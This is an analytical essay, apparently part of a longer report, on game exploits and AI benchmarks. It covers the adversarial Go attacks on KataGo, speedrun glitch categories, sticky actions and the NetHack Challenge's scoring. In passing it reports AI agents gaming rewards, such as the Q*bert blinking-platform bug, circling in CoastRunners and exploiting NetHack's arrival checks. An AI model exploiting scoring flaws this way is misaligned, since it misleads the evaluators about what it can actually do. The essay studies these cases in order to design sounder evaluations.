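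One objection is that "the point of the game" is too vague to guide decisions. Another, from Kretchmar, is that excellence is only one of the things that make a sport worthwhile. Some people value games as places to discover strange behaviour, and by that measure the *Q\*bert* run was a success. Interpretivists can reply that vagueness matters mostly in close cases, and that the umpire didn't need a complete theory of baseball to see that wrestling wasn't part of it. They can also accept that one program supports several games with different purposes, as long as people say which one they are playing.

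A drawback of this approach is that the umpire made up a new rule after the play, even though Mack had obeyed the rules in force. Both teams had at least accepted an umpire's authority beforehand, but most AI evaluations have nobody with that authority.

The games scholar Martin Ricksand applied formalism and interpretivism to glitchless speedruns and found that neither reliably determined which techniques to allow, so he turned to theories of fiction.

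### A Go program that won by passing

A dispute about the board game Go tested these ideas. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player removes an opponent's group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Roughly, whoever controls more of the board wins.

A finished Go board usually contains some "dead" stones, which their owner couldn't save if play went on. Human players agree on which stones are dead, remove them without capturing them, and count. If they can't agree, they play on or ask a referee. Automatic scoring can't rely on such an agreement, so programmers often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive. An empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so a few hopeless enemy stones can prevent a player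 from scoring a huge area.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an "adversary" program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could check what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but during a match it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

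The adversary took one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo rated its chances of winning as very high and passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary got its corner, while KataGo got nothing for its much larger area because of the stray stones. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, acknowledges that KataGo was "in a way" right that it was winning, since it could easily have captured most of those stones.

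This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, meaning that KataGo played its network's suggestions without looking ahead. In that mode, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although it beat KataGo, the adversary lost to human amateurs. A simple hand-written program that played random moves around the edge, and passed when passing would win, won 45% of its games when KataGo played black.

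The attack failed once KataGo did a little search, which researchers measure in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. The adversary's best win rate was 87.8% when KataGo used 8 visits and 8% when it used 16, and from 32 visits the adversary could not exploit it. The paper's first version had reported wins in over 80% of games against KataGo with 64 visits, but Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

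### Was it a technicality?

Many Go players thought the researchers' win over KataGo didn't count. In a 2022 forum thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one player complained that the researchers had beaten only "the server, or the ruleset". Every rule set on the Online Go Server (OGS) includes a step for removing dead stones, so KataGo would have won there. A former moderator recalled a player who had earlier found a way to make a bot pass too soon and used it from several accounts. The moderator called this player a cheat and shut the bots down for a few days until their owner fixed them.

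In the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, some critics argued that KataGo had played by different rules from the ones used to score it. One thought KataGo deserved congratulations for caring about what human players care about.

This version of the complaint was wrong. KataGo had trained under many rule sets, and its network takes the current rules as input. Wang and colleagues used a variant of Tromp-Taylor that was at least as common in training as any other. They had also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to people.

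The variant removes some dead stones, but only from territory whose surrounding stones the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's territory in the published examples did not meet that condition. At least one critic checked this and withdrew the objection. A little search was also enough for KataGo to predict that it would lose by passing, which means it was playing under the same scoring rules as the adversary.

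A narrower objection still stands, that people rarely run KataGo with so little search and the network's job is to suggest moves for the search to check. One commenter said that David Wu, KataGo's creator, was untroubled because the losing positions were artificial and search fixed the problem. It seems right that the attack revealed little about KataGo as people use it, though it did expose a real gap in what the network had learned.

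The winner depends on which of the three theories is applied. A formalist awards the win to the adversary, because both programs played under written rules fixed before the match. A conventionalist would award it to KataGo on the Online Go Server, but to the adversary in a computer contest where everybody expects automatic scoring. An interpretivist would probably favour KataGo in both settings, since Go is about surrounding territory and capturing stones, and KataGo had done that better.

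### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. But the patch created another weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first will lose stones, so the right choice is to pass, but the patched KataGo had to move. Another adversary learned to set up these positions.

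The main new adversary found a different attack, which also worked on the unpatched version. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a closed loop. In one game on the *Adversarial policies in Go* site, the adversary starts surrounding such a group on move 74, using apparently dead stones, and takes more than 100 moves to finish. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the group. Wu suspects that as information travels around the loop, the network counts the same liberties several times and so rates the group as very safe.

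A player who captures a group that large doesn't need a special scoring rule to win. The cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Under normal human conditions and without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote that the new attack seemed to answer the concern about technicalities. These wins would count under all three theories because the moves were legal, human players recognise them as captures, and capturing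 is a central skill in Go.

The wins still don't show that the attacker is better at Go in general, since the cyclic adversary also loses to amateurs. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he was not confident he could do so consistently. Pelrine, by contrast, won after giving his opponent a nine-stone head start, because the attack targets a specific blind spot.

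### How well did later defences work?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

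In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo uses. The table gives the attackers' results.

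| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passing | No search | 99.9% |
| Ban on early passing | Passing | No search | 0% |
| None | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
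| The same, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

More search still helped the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the table fell to 27% at 65,536 visits and the 81% fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but the protection did not extend to new variants, even though humans barely notice the difference.

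The "gift" attack also depends on a rule. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return, but the superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. This attack is harder to call a technicality, because most rule sets include superko to prevent endless games, and KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

### Can an agent break a convention it was never told about?

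The passing adversary learned from wins and losses under automatic scoring, and nothing in its training indicated that people remove dead stones. *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games* (2025) quotes the philosopher A. J. Kreider, who defines cheating as breaking a covenant with the other players. He adds that without a covenant there is neither cheating nor playing. By this definition, neither the adversary nor the *Q\*bert* agent cheated, because neither had agreed to anything. The person who used the same kind of trick on the Online Go Server more plausibly cheated, because they had joined a community that expects honest games.

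But a player can break a convention without being to blame. Someone new to soccer who plays on past an injured opponent has broken with custom, even if they had never heard of it. Officials penalise a sprinter for a false start whether or not it was deliberate. Researchers can likewise throw out a score without accusing the agent of anything. An agent's ignorance bears on whether it cheated, but not on whether its result should stand.

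Testers and their readers can share conventions even if the agent can't. Wang and colleagues named their scoring rules, published the games and reported that amateurs could beat their adversary. One of them admitted on LessWrong that they could have explained the rules better, which might have prevented much of the argument.

### Can designers' intentions settle the matter?

It can be hard to know what a game's designers intended, as with the early *Super Mario* glitches. *some new rules of the game* makes the more general point that a released game never fully matches its makers' original concept. Designers may also have had no intention about a particular case. For example, the people who wrote baseball's rules before 1887 had probably never imagined a player who would score and then obstruct the catcher.

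KataGo's creator, Wu, discussed the attack online while the argument went on, but knowing his view did not settle it. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the network's failure to recognise the lost positions was "either a bug or a feature", depending on what one thinks KataGo is for. Wu wanted a strong program that people would enjoy using, and he could be satisfied with KataGo while Wang and colleagues were right about the weakness in its network.

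It also matters whose intentions count. Wu designed KataGo, but he did not design Go or the match. A video game evaluation likewise involves both the game's makers and the researchers who turned the game into a test. The makers may be impossible to ask and probably never thought about AI agents, but the researchers know what they hope to measure and can write down what they will accept before any agent plays.

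Some people object that following a game's rules gives too much weight to its author's wishes. Nguyen, in *The right way to play a game*, replies that rules define what the game is, not how players should interpret it. On that view, a written ban on the blinking-platform exploit in *Q\*bert* would count because it defined the game the agent had to play, but a programmer's unspoken wish would not count.

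## How do speedrunners decide which glitches are allowed?

Speedrunners have mostly given up on a single rule for which glitches count. They keep several lists of records for the same game, each with its own rules, so a run that breaks one list's rules can still hold the record on another. Early on, many players sent their runs to Twin Galaxies, a record-keeper that refused glitches. In 2007, Andrew Gardikis submitted a run of *Super Mario Bros.* to Speed Demos Archive, which allowed glitches, and two of them helped him take more than five seconds off his time.

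### The main categories

In any%, the broadest category, runners only have to reach the end and can usually use any glitch. A 100% run has to complete everything in the game, and the game's players define what that includes. Glitchless runners avoid a list of banned tricks. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the list includes wall jumps, clipping into walls and the "wrong warp", which makes a pipe lead somewhere the game's designers didn't intend.

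The rules of a speedrun category don't always match what the game's designers intended. In the warpless category of *Super Mario Bros.*, runners can't use the warp zones, shortcuts that Nintendo hid in the game on purpose, but they can use wall jumps, which are a glitch. Warp zones are presumably banned so that runners race through all 32 levels.

Tool-assisted speedruns have separate records. Their makers play in an emulator that can pause after every frame. They choose the buttons for the next frame, look at the result, and return to a saved state if they think they can do better. They can also read the game's memory and write scripts that search for the best inputs. The finished run is a list of inputs that anyone can replay. Some makers also replay the list on a real console, to rule out runs that depend on an emulator fault.

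In 2003, a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* spread online without a label. Many viewers took it for a person playing and felt cheated when its maker explained how he had done it. Such runs cause much less trouble now that websites label them and don't rank them against human play.

### Who makes the rules and checks the runs?

Volunteer moderators run the *Super Mario Bros.* leaderboard on Speedrun.com, check the videos players submit, and vote on the rules. No company or federation governs speedrunning records. Players may use an original console or one of a few approved emulators. They may also use a keyboard, but it must not register left and right at the same time, because Nintendo's standard controller can't do that.

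Top players have a stake in these votes. In early 2026, a majority voted to ban switching between a keyboard and a controller during a run. Niftski, a leading American runner who had been switching, accused a rival of rigging the vote. The moderators reversed the ban in July after further complaints.

People check human runs mostly by watching the video, but tool-assisted play can show whether a claimed time was possible. In 2018, Twin Galaxies removed a 1982 record of 5.51 seconds in the racing game *Dragster* after an experiment indicated that even a tool-assisted run couldn't match it.

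### *Super Mario Bros.* in numbers

The table gives the fastest times as of November 2026.

| Rules | Human record | Tool-assisted record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any%, never left and right together | 4:54.299 | 4:54.265 | 0.034 seconds (2 frames) |
| Any%, left and right together allowed | Not open to humans | 4:54.032 | – |
| Glitchless | 5:02.685 | 5:02.485 | 0.200 seconds (12 frames) |

Niftski holds the human records for both glitchless and any%. GamesRadar+'s *A new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record is just 12 frames* covers the glitchless record, from January 2024. He set the any% record on October 31, 2026, and 24 Канал's *Забавный маскарад обернулся историческим прорывом*, a Ukrainian report, gives the time and the two-frame gap. He was dressed as Mario because viewers had donated $1,000 for him to do it. In Bailey's *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world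 record*, he credits the costume with calming his nerves.

Pressing left and right together lets the software finish another 14 frames sooner. Banning glitches makes the best human time 8.386 seconds, or 504 frames, slower. In this game, that difference is about 250 times the gap between the best human run and the best tool-assisted run under the same any% rules. The gap is so small partly because people have spent years learning to copy the software's tricks, and it would probably be much larger in a game that few people had practised.

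These times are also a coarse measure of skill. According to GamesRadar+'s *There's a new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record*, the game checks only once every 21 frames, about 0.35 seconds, whether the player has finished a level. Except in the last level, a player who finishes a few frames sooner often has to wait for the same check and gains nothing. In September 2023, Niftski became the first person to match the tool-assisted pace in all seven earlier levels, so later records have had to come from the last level alone.

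Equipment also matters. Niftski's main rival, LeKukie, played for a long time on a Brazilian console that runs slightly slower than other models. GamesRadar+'s *The "greatest speedrun accomplishment of all time" is in sight* reports that other runners, including Niftski, helped pay for a full-speed one for him.

Two times are comparable only if the clocks started at the same point. Makers of tool-assisted runs often count from power-on to the last button press, while human runners start the clock about when the player gains control of Mario. A tool-assisted run that takes 4:54.032 on the human runners' clock takes 4:57.31 when counted from power-on. Scully-Blaker seems to have mixed the two clocks in a footnote to *A Practiced Practice* (2014), which makes a human record of 4:57.69 appear to be within frames of the tool-assisted run. On the same clock, the human was almost 3.7 seconds behind,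 or about 220 frames.

### A dispute over *The Lost Levels*

In March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick accidentally crashed the game in the final level of *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.* Other players traced the crash to a bug that makes the console treat button presses as program instructions. Speedrunners call this arbitrary code execution, and SethBling's 45-second run of *Super Mario World* relied on the same idea.

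A team used the bug to make a tool-assisted run that skipped from the final level to the ending. The run took 7:44.818, about 20 seconds less than the existing record of 8:04.83. They submitted it to TASVideos, a site that judges and publishes tool-assisted runs, and its members argued about whether it should replace the old one.

The judge at first thought the new run belonged in the existing category. The site usually gives runs that glitch straight to the ending a separate category, but most of those skip at least half the game, and this one cut the time by only about 4%. If the goal is to beat the game as fast as possible, the new run looked like an ordinary improvement.

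HappyLee, who made the old record, objected that touching the final axe and saving the princess is a different goal from ending the game with a glitch. One of the new run's makers also did not want it to replace HappyLee's run. But another member noticed a problem with relying on the axe. The team had 20 seconds to spare, so their code could create an axe near Mario, let him touch it, and still beat the old time.

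After talking to the site's staff, the judge changed their mind and gave the new run its own category. The judge accepted that a skip could be major even if it saved little time. With a cutoff in seconds, if the glitched route kept getting faster, the site would also have had to bring the old record back at some point nobody could predict. The judge concluded that "the only real criterion we have is community consensus".

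The new category has stayed active. HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues saved another nine frames in *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* (2026). According to *Mario's Next ACE*, a 2025 newsletter on Speedrun.com, runs by human players would probably be split too, but it was still open whether the glitched or the unglitched runs would keep the name any%.

### The code-execution glitch of 2026

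Some of the same people then looked for a way to run their own code in the original *Super Mario Bros.* threecreepio, who started the search in early 2025, was confident that it was impossible. The method they eventually found works only on the version Nintendo sold on disk in Japan. The disk system copies the game's program into memory that a glitch can overwrite, which can't happen with a cartridge. The run goes roughly as follows:

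1. The player beats the game once, which replaces some enemies with tougher ones, and starts again as Luigi. The player then enters the "Minus World", a glitched area where the game reads part of its own program as a list of enemies.
2. The player steers a beetle so that only one enemy slot is free when Bowser, who needs two, appears. The game looks for a second slot, runs past the end of its list and overwrites the first zero it finds.
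3. The second time this happens, it corrupts the number that records whether Luigi is walking, jumping or climbing. The console then reads the height of a nearby squid as an instruction. If the squid is at the right height, this changes one byte of the program, in the part that handles power-ups.
4. The player resets the console and starts World 3-1. Once a mushroom has risen out of its block, the altered program makes the console read the controllers as instructions. Twelve frames of button presses convince the game that the player has just finished World 8, and the ending plays.

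The team got the run to work on a real console at least three times, but it doesn't work every time. The console's processor and graphics chip start up slightly out of step, in one of four random ways, and this can change what the processor reads. The trick doesn't work at all on consoles with an older graphics chip. The reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge* raised the question of whether an emulator and a console run the same game, but here even two consoles can behave differently.

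The glitch is slower than playing the game normally, and Kotaku expected it to get its own category even if somebody made it faster. Simplistic6502 and teammates submitted their run to the tool-assisted site, where the judge accepted it as a "game end glitch" in the Alternative class and remarked that such runs are rarely slower than any%.

One member voted "meh", noting that the run was neither the fastest nor the first to execute code in the game, since an earlier run had done so by swapping cartridges. HappyLee, who had worked on the new run, replied that speedrunners normally ban cartridge swaps. The member also doubted that the site would have published similar work by three unknown people on an obscure game. That suspicion is hard to test, but it is a reasonable worry about decisions by consensus, because well-known players may find it easier to win support.

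### Finesse runs and deconstructive runs

The games scholar Scully-Blaker divides speedruns into two types. In a finesse run, the player acts like an extreme version of the ideal player a designer might imagine and uses no "game-breaking" glitches. In a deconstructive run, the player uses glitches to break scripted events and skip large parts of the game.

The distinction rests on implicit rules, which are what players assume about a game's world, such as that people can't pass through doors, and explicit rules, which are what the program permits. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a well-timed sideways hop lets Link pass through one particular door, which breaks the implicit rule. Scully-Blaker argues that nobody can break explicit rules, so speedrunners aren't cheating by that standard. This is close to the argument that a game's program is its rulebook, and it has the same weakness,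 because it permits everything.

Scully-Blaker's main example of a finesse run is Gardikis's *Super Mario Bros.* run of December 2011, which took just under 4:59. The run was more than three seconds faster than the fastest known tool-assisted glitchless run, so it almost certainly relied on tricks that glitchless runners may not use. Gardikis had been using two such tricks, the wrong warp and the wall jump, since 2007. Scully-Blaker could argue that these tricks don't break the game because they leave its story intact, but the article never defines "game-breaking".

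In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Martin Ricksand further objects that it is unclear whose assumptions define the implicit rules, since a game's first players may expect different things from today's. He also points out that many tricks fit neither type. For example, runners of *Ocarina of Time* sometimes let Link die on purpose because he revives closer to where they want to go. An ideal player wouldn't do that, but it isn't a glitch either, because the designers meant death to work that way.

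### A test based on the game's fiction

Ricksand proposes a different test for glitchless runs, under which a player may use a mechanic if and only if using it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. The test concerns what can happen in that world, so the run doesn't have to tell a sensible story. It rules out most cheat codes, because nothing in most games' fiction makes the hero invincible.

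Clipping through a wall usually fails Ricksand's test, because walls in the fiction are solid. Scully-Blaker would normally call such a run deconstructive, and the door trick in *Ocarina of Time* skips three dungeons. But Ricksand notes that another dungeon in the same game is full of solid-looking walls that the player is supposed to walk through. He uses these walls to argue against Scully-Blaker's implicit rules, but they also mean that his own test has to consider each wall separately.

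Suppose Link jumps off a ledge with a lit bomb and the explosion throws him to a place he is meant to reach later. This sequence break fits neither of Scully-Blaker's types, since ideal players don't blow themselves up and the bomb works as designed. Ricksand allows it because explosions push people in the game's world, and no law of nature requires Link to visit places in a particular order. Ricksand would still reject a sequence break that depends on clipping through a wall, because of the clip.

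An ordinary jump timed to a single frame passes both tests, because Scully-Blaker would count it as finesse and Ricksand would say it doesn't contradict the fiction. Neither test depends on whether a person or a program pressed the button, so neither can be used to decide whether superhuman timing is fair.

The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* is a harder case for Ricksand's test. It comes from a fault in how the game handles collisions, and the glitchless rules ban it. But on screen Mario just jumps off a wall, which seems no stranger than the other things he does, so the test might allow a trick that almost everyone calls a glitch.

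Ricksand admits that some cases will stay unclear. For instance, Link gains height by swinging his sword in mid-air, and one could say that the sword's weight carries him. Fans could even explain every glitch as magic, but Ricksand answers that they shouldn't add anything to the fiction that the game doesn't support. He also concedes that the test gives no guidance for abstract games, so it would be of little use for a game like *Tetris*.

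### Are glitchless rules arbitrary?

Ricksand calls the current rules arbitrary. Runners of *Ocarina of Time* voted on which tricks to ban, and acknowledged on their rules page that a glitch is hard to define. They had two glitchless categories, one of which allowed tricks that the other banned. If they later vote to change the list, a run that was a record can become invalid.

A similar oddity in *Super Mario Bros.* is that Mario speeds up faster when he moves backwards. Runners exploit this with a difficult trick called fast acceleration. GamesRadar+ reports that Niftski hoped to use it several times in the last level to improve his glitchless record. It isn't obvious why fast acceleration is more acceptable than a wall jump.

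The choice of glitches on the lists does seem arbitrary, but this does less harm than it might appear to. The length of a marathon is arbitrary too, and runners can still compare their times because they all cover the same distance. Ricksand would accept disqualifying most current glitchless runs in exchange for rules based on a principle. That is a lot to give up for a test that would still need somebody to judge the hard cases. A more serious problem with voting is that competitors can influence the rules and change them after a run.

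### What can AI researchers borrow?

AI researchers could easily adopt similar categories. The researchers who trained the *Q\*bert* agent could have reported one score for all its games and another for games without the blinking platforms, so that readers could use whichever suited their question. Researchers who compare an agent with a human record, as in SpeedrunBench, need to take the record from a category whose rules match the agent's. They could also publish the agent's inputs so that others can replay its games, at least when the environment is deterministic.

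Speedrun records are less useful as a model for measuring reliability, because only a player's best attempt counts. In 2016, the record holder darbian estimated that he could do one trick in *Super Mario Bros.* about 10% of the time and another about 3% of the time. If the two were independent, he would manage both in roughly one run in 330. A speedrunner can discard the failed runs, but anyone measuring how well an agent usually plays has to count them. By speedrunning standards, the *Q\*bert* agent's result would be its best score, even if it rarely reached that score.

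Speedrunners can set records using tricks that other players discovered. For example, a player called sockfolder worked out a practical way to do one important *Super Mario Bros.* glitch by writing a program to search through Mario's possible movements, and other people then used this method to set records. Speedrunners accept this because the record is for carrying out the run. AI researchers, however, often want to know whether an agent can find a solution by itself.

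The biggest difference between speedrunners and AI agents is that speedrunners choose a category before they start and know what it forbids. An agent often receives only a goal, such as a high score or an end state. In effect, its designers have entered it in any%, which usually allows glitches, even if they wanted a glitchless run. To rule out glitches, they have to state the ban in the instructions if the agent can read them, or build it into the environment or the reward if it can't.

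## How do benchmarks exclude exploits or count them?

An evaluator who learns that an agent won through an exploit can count the score anyway, patch the game and rerun the test, void the run, report it separately, or change the test so that the exploit no longer helps. The first four options work only after someone has noticed the exploit, while changing the test can also stop exploits that nobody has found yet. Atari researchers have a standard way of doing this.

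### What each option costs

Counting a score achieved through an exploit takes no extra work, and readers who also see a description of the exploit aren't misled. But people often copy scores into other tables without the description, and the *Q\*bert* average of 263,242 then looks like very good ordinary play.

Patching is more work, because scores from before and after the fix come from slightly different games. The organisers of the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 contest on the dungeon game, dealt with this by fixing small bugs in their test software during the first month, then freezing it and running every evaluation on the frozen version (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). Sometimes a game's own developers do the patching, and *NetHack*'s have removed bugs that earlier bots often exploited to get ahead. A patch can also create a new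 vulnerability, as the ban on early passing did in KataGo.

Voiding a run is quicker, but it doesn't undo the training. If the *Q\*bert* researchers had dropped the eight games that reached nearly a million points, the other 22 would still have come from a network that had learned to hop around to trigger the bug. Their average wouldn't show how well the same method plays without the bug. The Go-Explore team avoided this problem by removing the treasure-room runs before training its final network.

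Speedrunners report results separately for each category. SpeedrunBench (Fujinuma et al.) does something similar for *Astray*, a maze puzzle. It gives one set of results for agents that had no access to the game or its documentation, and another for agents that could load the maze and simulate it themselves. This works well as long as somebody can tell which category a run belongs to.

Evaluators can change the test by changing the reward, as the hide-and-seek researchers did when they penalised agents for running away, or by making the game less predictable.

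### The Brute

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment originally started every game in the same state, so the same sequence of inputs always produced the same game. An agent could do well by memorising a good sequence and replaying it, regardless of what was on the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every sequence of inputs and screens it has encountered, with the points each one earned. Because nothing is random, it needs to try each input only once at each point in the tree. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in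 45 of 55 Atari games.

Their remedy was sticky actions. On each frame, the environment ignores the agent's new input with probability ς and repeats the previous one:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

Here aₜ is the input the agent chose and Aₜ is the one the game received. Machado and colleagues set ς to 0.25. This method changes only the inputs that reach the game, not the game's program.

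They trained the Brute and two learning agents with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames each. One learning agent was DQN, a neural network that chooses each input based on what is on the screen. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, fixed game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, fixed game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
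| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the fixed games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With sticky actions it lost at least 60% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. This is probably because the same sequence of inputs now led to many different games, so the Brute rarely returned to a situation it had stored.

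The other learning agent, which used a simpler method called Sarsa, lost 18% in *Asterix* and 19% in *Space Invaders*. Machado and colleagues concluded that only the Brute's performance dropped substantially, which is fair by comparison. But they also wanted a method that made the games no harder for agents that don't rely on memorising, and a loss of almost a fifth suggests they didn't fully succeed. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for this kind of research, reports that sticky actions usually lower scores but leave the stronger of two tested agents ahead. The framework turns sticky actions on by default.

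A random wait at the start of each game is a weaker remedy, because the game is as predictable as before once the wait ends. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can still use a bug that needs perfectly timed inputs, and they mention one in *Q\*bert*. Random waits at the start of test games did not always stop the agent that found the blinking platforms, which is consistent with this warning.

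### What sticky actions stop, and what they let through

Suppose a trick needs ten inputs, each on an exact frame and different from the one before. Each lands on time with probability 0.75, so all ten do with probability 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, or about once in 18 attempts. Holding a button down for a second counts as only one change of input, because repeating the previous input makes no difference when the new input is the same.

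The result depends heavily on how exact the timing must be. If each input can arrive one frame late and the agent keeps pressing the button, the chance of success is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 for one input and about 0.52 for all ten. With two frames of leeway, the chance for all ten rises to about 0.85.

If failed attempts carry no penalty, an agent that tries the frame-exact version 50 times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Sticky actions therefore work best against long memorised sequences and tricks where a mistake is fatal.

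Sticky actions do little against bugs that don't require precise timing. The *StarCraft* agents that left the battle only had to walk out of an area, and a delay of a frame or two would not have stopped them. Box surfing would probably still work, since an agent can hold a box indefinitely. Sticky actions also don't fix a flawed scoring system. The *CoastRunners* boat might have missed a target now and then, but it would still have earned more by circling than by racing.

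Sticky actions also wouldn't work in a benchmark like SpeedrunBench, where agents write a list of inputs, replay it and edit it, because the same list must always give the same result. The agents' method is close to the Brute's, which Machado and colleagues wanted to exclude.

### How the NetHack Challenge rewarded caution

Sometimes the choice of measure is a problem even when no agent exploits a glitch. Winning *NetHack* means bringing the amulet back up through about 50 dungeon levels, which players call ascending. The game also keeps a score. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) described software that connects agents to the game. They thought the score was the best basis for comparing future methods, but doubted that rewarding an agent for points would be enough to teach it to win.

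The NetHack Challenge ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. Its organisers defended using the score by citing 20,000 winning games by humans, which averaged 6.98 million points. They also conceded that some experts try to win with as few points as possible, and that a win requires only 12,200 points.

No agent ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. The median doesn't depend on how high an agent's best scores are. Suppose one bot gets 1,000 points in six games out of ten and 30,000 in the other four, while another bot always gets 2,000. The first averages 12,600, but its median is 1,000, so the second ranks higher.

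The organisers also rotated the starting character, and some characters, such as the Tourist, are much weaker than others. A team could therefore raise its median most easily by keeping weak characters alive. Some entries never left the top levels of the dungeon. Others ended a game on purpose once they had enough points. This saved time, because each entry had one day to play 4,096 games. The winner's median was 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's score. One in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong character, passed 30,000 points.

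Dharna and colleagues present this as a case of agents farming points and neglecting the amulet. Hambro and colleagues explain that staying upstairs protected weak characters, which makes it look more like sensible caution, although many of the characters starved because the dungeon's upper levels contain little food. The top three entries were hand-written programs, so any such strategy in them was chosen by their programmers. A team that wanted the prize had little reason to attempt the actual task, which was too hard for every entry.

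More recent work often measures progress through the game instead of score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports the score, but its main measure is a progress metric from BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games. This removes the reward for farming points on the first level, but agents can exploit progress measures too. The *NetHack* agent that used hallucination in its Oracle task was supposed to reach the Oracle, which sounds like a pure test of progress, but it exploited the way the software checked whether it had arrived.

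### What current benchmarks forbid

Three recent benchmarks have language models or other agents play commercial games with many known glitches. None has a stated rule on using the glitches.

| Benchmark | What counts | What the rules limit | Rule on in-game glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench (2025) | Furthest checkpoint reached | Information, tools, human help, length of run | None stated |
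| PokéAgent speedrunning track (2025) | Milestones reached, then time | Access to the game, what chooses the final input, "cheating" | None stated |
| SpeedrunBench (October 2026) | Frames needed to reach the goal | Number of edits and test replays | None stated |

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten games from the 1990s, three of them secret. The model sees only the raw screen and gets a short description of the controls and the aim. The rules ban visual overlays, hints during play and any tool that reads the game's memory. A run ends after 20 times the length of a human walkthrough. Nearly all of these rules limit what the model can know or how long it can play, and few limit what it can do inside the game. One exception is the prompt for the shooting game *Doom II*, which tells the model never to change the difficulty setting.

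The scoring would give full credit for a sequence break, such as using a glitch to jump to the last level. The software compares each frame with images taken from YouTube walkthroughs. When a frame is close enough to the image for a checkpoint, the model gets credit for everything up to that point in the video, including any levels it skipped. *Doom II* also has a cheat code that takes the player to any level. Players type it during the game, the model's interface lets it type text, and the rules do not mention the code.

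The gap in the rules hardly mattered in 2025, when the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark and was too weak to skip to the end of a game. It matters more now because current models are far stronger.

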